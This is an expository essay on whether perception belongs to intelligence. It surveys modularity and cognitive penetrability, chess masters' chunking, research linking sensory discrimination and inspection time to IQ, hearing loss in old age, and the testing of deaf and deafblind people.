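In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in reversed arrowheads. The first line looks shorter, even to someone who has measured both and knows they are equal.

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor built a theory of the mind around the fact that such illusions persist even after people learn the truth. He separated *input systems*, such as vision, from *central systems*, which form beliefs and make plans. Input systems are *modules*. They work fast and automatically, each deals with one kind of information, and they are *encapsulated*, meaning that they cannot use what the person knows. *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (Block, 2023) includes other features from Fodor's list. A module has a fixed place in the brain, develops at a characteristic pace, and gives other systems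 little access to its inner workings. Central systems are not encapsulated, so a juror deciding whether a witness is lying can draw on anything she has ever learned. In the illusion, the ruler changes a person's belief about the lines, but the visual module cannot use that belief.

Pylyshyn (1999), in *Is vision continuous with cognition?*, accepted that knowledge affects what people take themselves to be looking at, but argued that it cannot affect *early vision*, the stage that works out the three-dimensional shapes of visible surfaces. On his account, thinking can influence vision at just two points. Before early vision starts, people can direct their attention to one place or property rather than another. After it finishes, they can use anything they know to identify what they see. For example, early vision may work out the shape of a woman across the street, but deciding that she is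 Ms Jones can depend on knowing that Ms Jones is in town this week.

Pylyshyn calls a process *cognitively penetrable* if a person's beliefs and goals can change its results in a way that makes sense given the content of those beliefs and goals. Solving a crossword is penetrable, because new information sensibly changes the answers. Early vision is not penetrable, although it resembles problem-solving in that it selects one scene from all those that could have produced the image in the eye. To do this, it uses built-in assumptions about light and geometry, which stay the same whatever the person believes.

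Cathleen Moore replied to Pylyshyn in *Cognitive impenetrability of early vision does not imply cognitive impenetrability of perception* (1999), arguing that early vision is at best one component of perception. If she is right, the border Pylyshyn described could be real and still leave part of perception on the same side as thinking.

### Do wishes change what people see?

In 1947 Jerome Bruner and Cecile Goodman reported that children saw coins as larger than cardboard discs of the same size, and that the effect was stronger in poor children than in rich ones. According to Pylyshyn, the study inspired about 300 experiments in the next decade. Interest faded when other researchers could reproduce the effect only if people judged the size from memory, not while looking at the coins.

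The idea that thought can change what people see came back in the 1990s. Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, counted more than 175 papers published since 1995 that reported effects of desires, emotions, actions or language on what people see. They argued that none of these effects is a convincing case of thought changing visual processing. They accept that a person can change what she sees by closing her eyes, but say this changes only the input to vision, not the processing. They attribute the reported effects to six pitfalls and give at least one worked example of each.

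| Pitfall | Reported effect | What a follow-up found |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only where the theory predicts an effect | Remembering a bad deed makes a room look darker | The effect also appeared where a real change in vision would have cancelled itself out |
| Confusing judgement with perception | Throwing a heavy ball makes the target look farther away | People gave longer distances when asked how far away the target felt, but not when asked how far away it looked |
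| Participants guessing the purpose | A heavy backpack makes a hill look steeper | The effect vanished when experimenters said the backpack held monitoring equipment |
| Differences in the images themselves | A Black face looks darker than a White face of equal average brightness | The difference survived blurring, even among people who thought the two faces had the same race |
| Shifts of attention | People can choose which side of a drawn cube appears in front | The switch depends on which corner they attend to |
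| Memory | People recognise briefly flashed moral words more easily than other words | Words about clothing had the same advantage, probably because related words bring each other to mind |

### The El Greco test

The best-known test for the first of these pitfalls comes from art history. El Greco painted figures with oddly long bodies, which some people once wrongly attributed to an eye defect that stretched everything he saw. Such a defect would have stretched his view of the canvas as much as his view of the man he was painting, so the two distortions would have cancelled out and he would have painted a man of normal proportions.

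Firestone and Scholl applied this reasoning to the study in which participants remembered something ethical or unethical they had done and then rated the brightness of the room by choosing a number. Firestone and Scholl replaced the numbers with a row of grey patches.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that the room has a brightness of 60 and that guilt makes everything look 10% darker. The room then looks like 54 to a guilty participant, so she should choose a lower number than an innocent one. But a grey patch with a true brightness of 60 also looks like 54 to her, so it still matches the room, and she should choose the same patch as everyone else. If guilt darkened everything people saw, the effect should have disappeared in the new version. Participants who had remembered a bad deed still chose a darker patch, so the effect did not come from guilt making everything look darker.

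A second experiment tested the report that doorways look narrower to people holding a wide rod. In the original study, participants told an experimenter how far to pull out a measuring tape to match the gap between two poles. Firestone and Scholl replaced the tape with another pair of poles, which formed a second doorway. If the rod made doorways look narrower, it should have narrowed both, and the two distortions should have cancelled out. Participants still set the second doorway too narrow. Later experiments traced the effect to what participants thought the experimenters expected.

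This test has an advantage over most attempts to refute an effect because it relies on the effect appearing where it should not. Most attempts have to show that the effect fails to appear, so critics can answer that the researchers tested too few people.

The test works only if the supposed distortion would affect both things being compared. If guilt made whole rooms look darker but not small patches, participants could choose a darker patch because the room really did look darker to them. Vision would be strange if it worked that way, but the test can't rule it out. The test also can't assess effects confined to a single kind of object, such as the report that a banana in a black-and-white photograph looks slightly yellow, if the comparison is with a plain patch. Firestone and Scholl respond to that report by inviting readers to look at such a photograph. They predict that readers won't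 see any yellow, though the published effect is far larger than the smallest difference in colour people can notice and so should be visible.

### Replies and remaining doubts

Several of the follow-ups show that a result could be explained without thought affecting perception, but not that this explanation is correct. Firestone and Scholl admit that, although blurring the faces showed that differences in the images are enough to make one look darker, perceived race could still be responsible for the effect in the original pictures. They put the burden of proof on those who report such effects, but someone who already thinks of the mind as one continuous system might put it on those who deny them.

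Attention is the weakest point of their case. They compare it to moving one's eyes or turning off a light. Turning off a light has the same effect on vision whether someone does it on purpose or by accident, and attending to a flower makes it look clearer whatever the reason for attending. They argue that attention therefore changes the input and not the processing. But a person who shifts her attention without moving her eyes still receives the same light, so the change happens somewhere inside her visual system. They also grant that attention can sometimes do more than change the input, by helping to select which interpretation of an image a person sees, and that they have fewer follow-up studies for this pitfall than for the others.

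Ned Block, who invented the lookup-table machine, takes a position between the two sides. Block thinks that cognition penetrates perception quite often, and discusses attention, ambiguous figures and mental imagery in this connection, but he still thinks the two are different in kind. Plants and animals also influence each other constantly, and bees' colour vision evolved together with the colours of flowers, but biologists still treat bees and flowers as different kinds of thing. If Block is right, experiments on whether beliefs affect vision cannot by themselves settle whether vision and belief are different in kind.

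### Block's border

Block therefore looks for a difference in how perception and thought represent the world. He starts from effects that tend to occur together in perception. Gross, in *Iconicity, 2nd-Order Isomorphism, and Perceptual Categorization*, lists four of them:

- *Adaptation*: after someone has stared at a waterfall, the rocks beside it seem to drift upwards.
- *Rivalry*: if each eye receives a different picture, people usually see one and then the other, in alternation.
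- *Pop-out*: a single red dot among green ones catches the eye at once, however many green ones there are.
- *Illusory contours*: three discs with notches cut out of them can make people see the edges of a triangle on blank paper.

Block explains these signs by three deeper features. Perception is *iconic*, meaning roughly that it represents things as a picture or a thermometer does, with differences in the representation mirroring differences in the world. It is *nonconceptual*, because a creature can see a colour without having a concept of it, as Block argues from studies of infants. It is also *nonpropositional*, meaning that it does not have the form of a statement. A picture can show a mat, but it cannot express the statement that there is no cat on the mat. Thought can have some of these features but does not need them. For example, a person who imagines turning a sofa to see whether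 it will go through a door is thinking with picture-like material.

Objections come mainly from such cases. *On Block's delineation of the border between seeing and thinking* (2024) argues that much of thought inherently depends on iconic representations. *Between Perception and Thought* adds that Block has actually separated one elite form of thought, the kind that resembles statements, from everything below it. That paper proposes drawing the border by *stimulus-dependence*, roughly whether a mental state depends on what is affecting the senses. The imagined sofa then falls clearly on the side of thought, because nobody has to be looking at a sofa to imagine one.

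Core knowledge, such as a child's basic sense of number or of causes, is harder for Block to place on either side of the border. Psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke hold that it combines features of perception and thought in a single kind of representation. Block suggests that it may instead be a mixture of two kinds, like oil and vinegar, and he writes in his preface that he struggled with this issue more than any other. The dispute matters for ARC puzzles because they are designed for solvers who already have core knowledge.

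Block imagines a robot whose cameras deliver statements about individual pixels, from which it infers what is in front of it. In his view, such a robot has thoughts produced by its sensors but no perception. NARS seems to fit this description when it classifies handwritten digits, yet its designers call the process perception. Block says he is less sure about robots than about animals, and *Seeing fast and thinking slow*, a review of his work, treats it as an open question whether his signs of perception extend to artificial systems.

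### What a chess master sees

A sharp border between seeing and thinking could still leave some intelligence on each side. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied chess, which looks like pure reasoning, and found that masters consider no more moves than weaker players, and perhaps fewer, but start with better ones. He also found that masters could rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds.

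In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated this test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a board for five seconds and then placed pieces on an empty board from memory. Some positions came from real games, while others had the same pieces scattered at random. The table shows the average number of pieces each player placed correctly after one look. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) estimated the figures in the last row from a graph.

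| Position | Master | Strong amateur | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a real game, 24–26 pieces | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| End of a real game, 12–15 pieces | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Random arrangement of middle-game pieces | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

The master's eyesight and general memory were the same for every board, so neither can explain why he did so well on one kind and so badly on the other. Chase and Simon proposed that he saw familiar groups of pieces, which they called *chunks*. If short-term memory holds about five items, storing groups of four instead of single pieces raises the number of pieces remembered from about five to about twenty.

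Chase and Simon timed the players to find the chunks. The master would put down several pieces in quick succession, pause, and then put down several more. When players copied a board that stayed in view, the pieces they placed after a single glance rarely came more than two seconds apart, so Chase and Simon treated a pause of two seconds or more as the boundary between chunks. Remembering particular games made little difference to the master's recall. He recognised four of nine extra positions, and recalled 83% of the pieces in those and 79% in the others.

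They concluded that years of practice turn slow, deliberate reasoning into fast, unconscious perceptual processing. They thought that a master who says he "sees" the right move is describing the process accurately.

Chess experts recall random positions slightly better than weaker players do, although textbooks later reported that experts lose their whole advantage on random boards. Gobet and Simon corrected this error after collecting 13 experiments in which players looked at random positions for ten seconds or less. The strongest group beat the weakest in 12 of them, and the exception was the 1973 study, which had three players. If skill made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would have a probability of 0.0017. An extra 400 points on the Elo scale, which chess federations use to rate players, is worth about one more recalled piece on a random board and about five on a real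 one.

The correction supports the theory of chunks. A player who knows many patterns will occasionally find one on a random board by chance, and a computer simulation also recalled more of the random boards as it learned more chunks from real games. Theories that attribute a master's memory to a deeper understanding of the game have more trouble explaining this result, because a random board contains nothing to understand.

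*The CHREST architecture of cognition* (Gobet and Lane, 2010) extended the idea well beyond chess. CHREST is a computer model of the mind in which perceiving and learning feed into each other. Researchers have used it to model expert behaviour, how children acquire language and the learning of physics. Gobet and Lane sum up its central theme as "cognition is perception" and recommend it to people trying to build artificial general intelligence.

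The word has a different meaning in that slogan than it has for Fodor and Pylyshyn, so the slogan need not contradict them. Recognising a chunk means matching what is on the board with patterns stored in long-term memory. Pylyshyn puts this after early vision, at the stage where we recognise the woman across the street as Ms Jones, and Firestone and Scholl count it partly as memory. A master and a beginner may well have the same early vision of the pieces and their squares, though only the master recognises a weak king. The master's patterns do not depend on sight. Gobet and Simon mention experiments in which Pertti Saariluoma read positions aloud one piece at a time, and the stronger players again remembered more.

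Anyone who excludes perception from intelligence has to decide what counts as perception. If perception ends with early vision, a chess master's skill is part of intelligence, although much of it is quick recognition rather than step-by-step reasoning. If perception includes recognition, most of what distinguishes him from a beginner falls outside intelligence. In either case, his skill doesn't make him unusually intelligent on Chollet's measure, because it took years of practice. Gobet and Simon report that the few studies available to them had found no general mental superiority in strong players. In one from 1927, masters did better than other people on tests with chess material but not on other tests. However, a handful of small studies could easily miss a modest difference.

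### What experiments on adults can settle

A natural boundary between seeing and thinking would be a convenient place to draw the limit of intelligence, but no one would have to draw it there. Even if future experiments proved Fodor entirely right about vision, someone could still count vision as part of intelligence, just as Hendrycks and colleagues count memory and reasoning as separate abilities and include both. If experiments proved instead that beliefs affect every stage of vision, someone could still define intelligence as whatever a person can do equally well by sight, touch or hearing.

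Adults are also the wrong subjects for studying development. They have been looking at things for twenty years or more, and a module that their beliefs don't affect now may have helped to form those beliefs earlier. Block's evidence also comes almost entirely from vision, so it is unclear how much of his account applies to senses that carry no information about space.

Such experiments are much more useful for measurement. Chase and Simon separated knowledge of chess from good eyesight by keeping the pieces and the viewing time the same and changing only the arrangement. Researchers can use the same method on other tasks. If beliefs cannot affect early vision, a tester can also check early vision separately and then assume that it produces the same description however well the person understands the problem.

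That assumption is no longer safe once recognition begins. In an ARC puzzle, early vision might detect the coloured cells and their edges, but a solver who changes her mind about the rule may also group the cells into different objects.

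## Correlations between sensory performance and intelligence test scores

Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who pioneered the measurement of human differences, believed that intelligence and keen senses go together. He reasoned that people learn about the world only through their senses, so anyone who can detect smaller differences has more information on which to base judgements. In 1883 he reported that able men were, on the whole, unusually good at telling nearly equal weights apart. The British psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, pointed out that Galton never followed this up with a systematic study.

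To test Galton's idea, researchers measure the senses and the intelligence of the same people and calculate the correlation between the two. A correlation is 1 or −1 when one measure predicts the other perfectly, and 0 when it does not help predict the other.

### Two opposite answers

In the 1890s James McKeen Cattell, who had worked with Galton, began giving Columbia University students a battery of about two dozen tests. The students judged pitches and weights, pressed a key when they heard a sound, crossed out every A on a page of 500 letters and repeated strings of digits. *The Correlation of Mental and Physical Tests* (Wissler, 1901) compared the results with the students' marks.

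| Compared with average marks | Students | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 227 | −0.02 |
| Crossing out A's | 242 | −0.09 |
| Naming colours | 112 | 0.02 |
| Memory for spoken digits | 121 | 0.16 |
| Memory for a passage of prose | 86 | 0.19 |
| Marks in gymnastics | 119 | 0.53 |

Wissler checked the purely sensory tests only roughly and found no correlations worth calculating. Marks in different subjects did correlate, at 0.75 for Latin and Greek.

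The gymnastics result is a reason for caution about using marks to measure intelligence. Columbia based the gymnastics mark chiefly on attendance, yet that mark correlated with the average mark about as closely as marks in one academic subject correlated with marks in another. Diligence may therefore have contributed a good deal to all the marks.

Spearman called Wissler's conclusions "blankly negative" and reached the opposite conclusion. He tested how well 24 children at a village school could tell apart pitches, shades and weights, and three people ranked the children for cleverness or common sense. All nine correlations between a sense and a ranking were positive. The smallest was 0.25 and the average was 0.38.

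### What poor measurements do to a correlation

Spearman argued that earlier researchers had overlooked the effect of careless measurement. Random errors pull a correlation towards zero, however many people take part. Many researchers had assumed that the errors would cancel out if they tested enough people, as they do in an average.

He demonstrated this with a target made of numbered horizontal bands. A man and a woman each shot at the same series of bands several times. Since they aimed at identical numbers, the correlation between their aims was 1, but the correlation between the numbers they hit was only 0.52. The man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36. These last two figures are *reliabilities*, which show how well repeated measurements agree. Spearman's correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.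 Here that gives 0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36), or about 1, which matches the correlation between their aims.

The correction works the same way for mental tests. Suppose a hearing test with a reliability of 0.6 and an intelligence test with a reliability of 0.8 correlate at 0.30. The corrected value is 0.30 / √(0.6 × 0.8) = 0.30 / 0.69, or about 0.43. This value estimates how closely the two abilities are related, but the correction doesn't make the hearing test better at predicting a particular child's intelligence test score.

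Some of the Columbia tests were crude. An observer tested the sense of touch by touching each student's hand five times and asking whether he felt one point or two. Students' first and fifth reaction times correlated at only 0.31. But Wissler denied that imprecision could explain his results, and he had a good argument for reaction time. He averaged up to five attempts, which is more reliable than using one, and no plausible correction for imprecision would turn a correlation of −0.02 into a substantial one.

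The students were also very alike. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, warns that too little variation in a sample leads researchers to seriously underestimate an effect. If reaction speed and intelligence correlate at 0.20 in the whole population, and students at a selective college vary only half as much in intelligence, the correlation among the students would be about 0.10. With 227 students, chance could easily move the result by 0.13 in either direction, so Wissler's −0.02 is compatible with a weak link. A correlation of 0.40 in the population would have left about 0.21 among the students, which he would probably have found.

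Unreliable measures and a narrow range of students therefore explain why Wissler could miss a modest relationship, but not why Spearman found such a strong one. At a preparatory school, Spearman compared boys' places in class with their ability to tell two pitches apart. Among the 22 boys taking music lessons, the correlation was 0.68 before any correction. With so few boys, the true value could plausibly be between about 0.36 and 0.86.

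He then estimated the correlation between what the sensory tests had in common and what the intelligence rankings had in common. In the village school, the sensory tests correlated with each other at 0.25 on average, the rankings with each other at 0.55, and the tests with the rankings at 0.38. The correction gives 0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25), which is slightly more than 1 and so impossible for a real correlation. Other ways of combining the scores gave similar results, and he settled on 1.00. He concluded that general intelligence and general sensory discrimination corresponded almost perfectly.

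The result depends heavily on that 0.25, which comes from only 24 children. If it had been 0.35, the result would have been 0.87. *g and Cognitive Elements of Information Processing* (Deary, 2002) reports that Spearman went further and speculated that discrimination was the psychological basis of differences in mental ability, withdrew the remark a few years later, and then repeated it.

### A century later

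Deary, Bell and colleagues (2004), in *Sensory discrimination and intelligence*, repeated Spearman's study with a similar group of schoolchildren. They used a structural equation model, which estimates what several tests share and then correlates the shared parts. General discrimination and general intelligence correlated at 0.92. They also applied the method to data other researchers had published in 2001 and found a correlation of 0.68 for both men and women.

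Individual tests can correlate weakly despite these high figures. Suppose a pitch test correlates at 0.5 with general discrimination, and a vocabulary test at 0.7 with general intelligence. If the two general abilities correlate at 0.92, the two tests will correlate at only 0.5 × 0.92 × 0.7, or about 0.32.

It is also doubtful that the shared part is sensory. An ability that helps people compare pitches, shades and weights cannot be located in the ear, the eye or the hand. It could be concentration, or the ability to remember the first tone while listening to the second. Spearman's preparatory school results suggest something similar. Pitch discrimination correlated with marks in classics at 0.66 but with musical ability at only 0.40, so he denied that pitch discrimination and musical ability shared a special sensitivity to sound.

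Much of the modern research uses a task called *inspection time*. In the usual version, two vertical lines of clearly different lengths appear for a fraction of a second before a pattern covers them. The participant says which line was longer and can take as long as she likes to answer. The experimenter shortens the exposure until the participant starts making mistakes. This measures how long she needs to see the lines to tell which is longer, regardless of how quickly she responds.

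People with higher intelligence scores tend to have shorter inspection times. A meta-analysis covering more than 4,100 people found an average correlation of −0.30, or −0.51 after corrections for measurement error and similar problems. The corrected correlation was −0.51 for adults and −0.44 for children, but the difference was not statistically significant. The link is well established, though inspection time accounts for only about 9% of the variation in scores, based on the uncorrected correlation.

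Researchers disagree about what the inspection time task measures. After more than 25 years of work on it, Nettelbeck (2001), in *Correlation between inspection time and psychometric abilities*, concluded that it captures low-level processes that contribute to intelligence, but not the speed of any single one. Tsukahara, Mashburn and colleagues (2025) argue that control of attention, more than mental speed, links basic sensory processes to reasoning about new problems. If they are right, a person with normal vision can do badly at comparing two briefly flashed lines because her mind wandered.

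Osmon and Jackson (2002), in *Inspection time and IQ*, point out that the intelligence tests in earlier studies often measured reasoning with visual puzzles. Scores on these tests may correlate with scores on a sensory test simply because both require good visual processing.

### Stripes that are harder to see when they are large

*A Strong Interactive Link between Sensory Discriminations and Intelligence* (Melnick, Harrison and colleagues, 2013) reported a much stronger correlation, using a test of motion perception. Oddly, people find it harder to tell which way a high-contrast striped pattern is moving when the pattern is large. Large moving areas are usually background, and nerve cells that respond to motion tend to respond less to them. The researchers flashed patterns of different sizes and measured how long each pattern had to be shown for each person to tell which way it moved.

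The *suppression index* is the logarithm of the time needed for a large pattern minus the logarithm of the time needed for a small one. Someone who needs 50 milliseconds for the small pattern and 200 for the large one has an index of 0.60, which is the base-10 logarithm of 200/50. The index correlated with IQ at 0.64 in a first study of 12 people and at 0.71 in a second study of 53 people, which used a full-length IQ test.

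People with high IQs were quicker than others with small patterns. They were slower with large patterns once Melnick and colleagues controlled for this advantage. This fits poorly with Galton's expectation that more intelligent people would be better at sensing in general. Melnick and colleagues suggest that perception and intelligence both depend on suppressing irrelevant information. They doubt that attention explains the result, because each pattern appeared alone and very briefly, and because similar suppression occurs even in anaesthetised animals.

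Shared visual content does not explain the correlation well either. The index correlated at 0.69 with verbal comprehension but only 0.47 with perceptual reasoning, the part of the test that relies most on pictures. If the visual puzzles caused the correlation, it should have been stronger for perceptual reasoning.

Melnick and colleagues also drew 9,999 random samples of 15 people from their second study and found a statistically significant correlation in 93% of them. This shows that a few unusual participants did not produce the result. But all the samples came from the same 53 people, so they provide little evidence about whether a new group would show the correlation.

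In 2018, Sandra Arranz-Paraíso and Ignacio Serrano-Pedraza tested 50 new volunteers. The motion task correlated with IQ at 0.43. A related task, in which a surrounding pattern makes a faint one harder to detect, correlated at −0.09, although an earlier study had found a very strong link between IQ and this kind of suppression. The motion result therefore looks real but weaker than it first appeared, and may not extend to visual suppression in general.

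### Seeing and hearing as broad abilities

Psychologists who study intelligence tests also came to include perception in their models, building on Spearman's work. Spearman had noticed that scores on nearly all mental tests correlate positively, and he proposed that a single general ability, later called *g*, explained this. Raymond Cattell, who was unrelated to the Columbia professor, divided *g* into *fluid* intelligence, for solving new problems, and *crystallised* intelligence, for using knowledge. His student John Horn added further abilities, including visual and auditory ones. In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test results and arranged the abilities in three layers. The *Cattell-Horn-Carroll model* combines their work.

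The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as mentally rotating a shape or telling similar speech sounds apart. These are grouped into broad abilities in the middle layer, including fluid reasoning, memory, visual processing and auditory processing. General intelligence is at the top.

The grouping comes from correlations. As a made-up example, suppose that tests of rotating shapes, imagining folded paper and recognising incomplete drawings correlate at 0.5 with each other and at 0.3 with vocabulary tests. The extra correlation among the three suggests a shared visual ability, while the 0.3 suggests something that all the tests have in common. A set of tests without sounds would never reveal an auditory ability, so the list of broad abilities partly reflects what psychologists have chosen to test. Horn himself rejected the top layer because he did not think positive correlations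 proved that a single general ability exists.

Joel Schneider and Kevin McGrew, who have revised this model, describe auditory processing as what the brain does with information from the ear, and they treat *visual processing* similarly. Visual processing is therefore different from eyesight. A man with cataracts would do badly on an eye chart but could still imagine a cube from behind. The model counts some perception as part of intelligence but excludes the sense organs. The AGI definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which takes its headings for sight and hearing from this model, makes much the same distinction.

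### Eyes, ears and test scores after seventy

The strongest correlations between acuity and intelligence come from studies of old people. In 1994 Ulman Lindenberger and Paul Baltes published results from 156 Berliners aged 70 to 103, who had taken tests of sight and hearing and 14 tests of reasoning, memory, speed, knowledge and fluency. Vision and hearing together accounted for 49% of the variance in intelligence and 93% of the age-related variance. Knowing a person's age therefore added very little to a prediction of their score based on their sight and hearing.

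The 93% figure is less decisive than it sounds. Suppose that acuity and test scores each correlate with age at −0.6 but are unrelated among people of exactly the same age. Across the whole group they would still correlate at 0.36, and acuity would appear to account for 36% of the age-related differences in scores. The Berlin figure is well above that, but it should be compared with a baseline like this rather than with zero.

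Spearman found the reverse problem in one of his groups, where the older members ranked higher for intelligence but had less acute senses. Sensory discrimination and intelligence therefore correlated at −0.39 after correction for unreliable measurement. Once he removed the influence of age, the correlation became 0.41. He put little weight on the figure because the group was so small, but the example shows how age can create or even reverse a correlation.

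If the connection found in Berlin is real, it could have several causes. An old woman may score badly because she cannot read the test sheet or hear the examiner, even if her reasoning is as good as ever. Or the ageing of her brain may have damaged her sight, hearing and reasoning together, which Lindenberger and Baltes called the *common cause* hypothesis. Years of poor hearing may also have led her to talk to fewer people and given her less to think about.

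In 2001, Lindenberger, Scherer and Baltes tested whether old people score low on intelligence tests because they see and hear poorly during the test. They gave the tests from the Berlin study to 218 adults aged 30 to 50. Some wore filters that reduced their vision, some wore ear protectors that reduced their hearing, and some wore both. If poor sight and hearing during the test explained old people's low scores, those wearing them should have lost points too, but they did not score measurably worse than people without filters or ear protectors.

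This result makes it unlikely that the old Berliners did badly mainly because they could not see or hear the questions. It fits the common-cause hypothesis but does not prove it, because an hour or two of simulated impairment cannot reproduce the effects of ten years of hearing loss. A forty-year-old may also have attention to spare for making out a muffled word, while an eighty-year-old may need all of it for the problem itself.

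### Hearing aids as an experiment

If long-term hearing loss itself damages thinking, treating it should help. The ACHIEVE trial, which Frank Lin and colleagues published in 2023, randomly assigned 977 Americans aged 70 to 84 with untreated hearing loss to receive hearing aids with counselling or a course of health education. Over three years, average overall cognition scores fell almost equally, by 0.200 standard units in the hearing-aid group and 0.202 in the health-education group.

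The participants came from two sources, however. About three-quarters were healthy volunteers recruited for the trial. The remaining 238 already belonged to a long-running study of heart disease, and they were older on average, had more risk factors for dementia and were declining faster. In this subgroup, scores fell by 0.211 with hearing aids and by 0.402 without them, so the decline was 48% smaller with hearing aids. The researchers had planned this comparison of the two sources before the trial, which makes the difference more credible than one found by chance. But a subgroup result in a trial with no overall effect still needs confirmation.

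A 2025 secondary analysis by James Pike and colleagues ranked all the participants by their predicted rate of decline, based on their characteristics at the start. In the quarter with the highest predicted risk, hearing aids slowed the decline by about 60%. This supports the explanation that the healthy volunteers declined too little in three years for any treatment to show a benefit. But the analysis used the same people as the original trial, so it is not independent confirmation.

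### Part, cause, effect or shared brain health

None of these correlations can establish that perception is part of intelligence. In Wissler's data, height and weight correlated about as strongly as marks in Latin and Greek, but height is not part of weight. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model includes visual processing because psychologists decided to count what certain tests measure as intelligence. They then used the correlations to organize those abilities.

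The trials of hearing aids suggest that hearing loss may speed up cognitive decline in old people who are already at risk. They provide no evidence on whether a child with slightly finer hearing grows up cleverer, as Galton's argument implies.

Intelligence could also cause good sensory scores, since a bright child may understand the instructions sooner and work out what to listen for. In that case, the correlation should weaken as everyone gets used to the task. The French psychologist Alfred Binet reported that it did, but Spearman found a higher correlation among people with some practice. A correlation that disappeared with practice would reflect how people cope with unfamiliar tests rather than how good their senses are.

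Shared brain health is the most likely explanation for much of the correlation in old age, since artificially blurring people's senses did not lower their test scores. This explanation is less obvious for healthy schoolchildren, though some brains may work more efficiently than others throughout life. Several of these explanations could be true together, and a correlation of 0.3 would be consistent with any of them. People born deaf or blind provide a better test of cause, because many lack a sense for reasons that left the rest of the brain unharmed.

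## People and animals whose senses or means of response differ

Illness or an inherited condition sometimes deprives a person of one sense or means of response but leaves their other abilities intact. Researchers could not ethically do this to a child, so most of what psychologists know about minds without sight or hearing comes from people who lost one of these senses or were born without it.

### Taught through the hand

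Laura Bridgman, born in New Hampshire in 1829, caught scarlet fever at age two. It destroyed her sight and hearing and most of her sense of smell and taste. She had begun to talk before the illness, but stopped soon afterwards. By seven she could knit and sew a little, and she communicated with her family through a few signs, such as a push for "go" and a pull for "come".

In 1837 Samuel Gridley Howe, who ran a school for blind children in Boston, began to teach language by touch to Laura Bridgman, a girl who was deaf and blind. He pasted labels with raised letters on a key, a spoon and other everyday objects, and she felt them until she could put loose labels on the right objects. Then he cut the labels into single letters, and she learned to arrange them into words. Howe thought that she only imitated him for several weeks, and then grasped that she could use the letters to tell someone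 else what was in her mind. She later studied school subjects, wrote letters and kept a journal.

Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. She had learned a few words by then, and kept making a sound for "water" after she had lost the others. She was six and had about 60 signs of her own when Anne Sullivan arrived to teach her in 1887. Sullivan spelled words into her palm, and within about a month Keller understood that the words were names. She graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904.

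William Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765) reported that English law treated a man born deaf, dumb and blind like an idiot, on the ground that he lacked the senses that supply the mind with ideas. Bridgman and Keller do not quite refute this reasoning, because both could see and hear for at least a year and a half and had begun to learn language. Marie Heurtin, a French girl reportedly deaf and blind from birth, is a better counterexample. She began to learn language at about ten, when nuns near Poitiers taught her signs by touch.

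All three had a sense of touch, and each had years of individual teaching. People remember them because the teaching worked, and nobody knows how many other deafblind children would have learned as much from the same teachers. Still, Keller's degree supports Turing's view that a pupil needs only some means of two-way communication with a teacher.

### Deaf people and late language

In 1915 Rudolf Pintner and Donald Paterson gave deaf children an intelligence test that depended on words. As a group, the children scored in the range that psychologists then took as a sign of mental disability. Pintner and Paterson concluded that the test had measured the children's lack of language and developed a test that needed no words.

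McCay Vernon reviewed 31 comparisons of deaf and hearing people on nonverbal tests, made between 1930 and 1966. Deaf people scored higher in 13 and lower in 11, and there was no significant difference in the other seven. Braden (1994) collected many more results in *Deafness, Deprivation, and IQ*, and found that deafness lowers scores on verbal tests but has little or no effect on nonverbal ones.

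Deaf children with deaf parents scored above the average for hearing children on nonverbal tests. Most deaf children have hearing parents who do not sign when the child is born, so they may go years without a language they can fully take in. Deaf parents who sign can give their child a language from birth. The causes of deafness also differ. Deafness often runs in the families of deaf parents, whereas other children may be deaf because of an infection or a difficult birth that also harmed the brain. Either difference could explain why deaf children with deaf parents score higher than other deaf children, but not why they score higher than hearing children.

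Apart from any effect of deafness itself, acquiring a first language late gives deaf people lasting difficulty with every form of language, including reading and any language they learn afterwards. Deaf children of hearing parents often acquire language late, so comparing them with hearing children cannot show whether a difference comes from missing sound or from missing language.

*The Importance of Sound for Cognitive Sequencing Abilities*, by Conway, Pisoni and Kronenberger, makes one of the main arguments that hearing itself contributes to general ability. It argues that because sound always arrives as a sequence, listening teaches a child to handle order and timing in general. Hearing adults do best on sequence tasks when they can hear the sequence, and deaf children had trouble with similar tasks. In 2018, Matthew Hall and colleagues tested the idea with deaf children who had signed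 from birth, deaf children who had hearing implants and had not signed from birth, and hearing children. All three groups learned a repeating sequence in a reaction-time task. None of them, including the hearing children, showed any learning on the type of task that had supported the argument about sound. This leaves little evidence that a child needs to hear to learn sequences, although a different task might still reveal a difference between the groups.

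### What changes when an examiner adapts a test

Psychologists usually have to change an existing test to use it with a deaf or blind person, and they need to know whether the changed version still measures the same ability.

Day, Adams Costa and Turner (2025), in *Testing Individuals Who Are Deaf or Hard of Hearing*, went through the parts of the WAIS-5, the current version of a widely used intelligence test for adults. They rated how well each would work in several forms of communication. A 5 means that an examiner can give the part with little or no change, and a 1 means that they advise against giving it. These are some of their ratings for people who use American Sign Language:

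| Part of the test | Rating | What signing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a pattern of shapes | 5 | Very little, if the person has time to look at the signer and then at the page |
| Repeating a list of digits | 3 | Memory for sounds becomes memory for things seen |
| Explaining what words mean | 2 | A sign may picture the meaning, and spelling the word on the fingers adds a decoding task |
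| Sorting spoken letters and numbers into order | 2 | Some signs overlap, such as those for 9 and F |
| General knowledge | 1 | A sign may give away the answer, and deaf people may have had less chance to overhear the facts |
| Arithmetic problems told in words | 1 | Translation can make a problem easier or harder |

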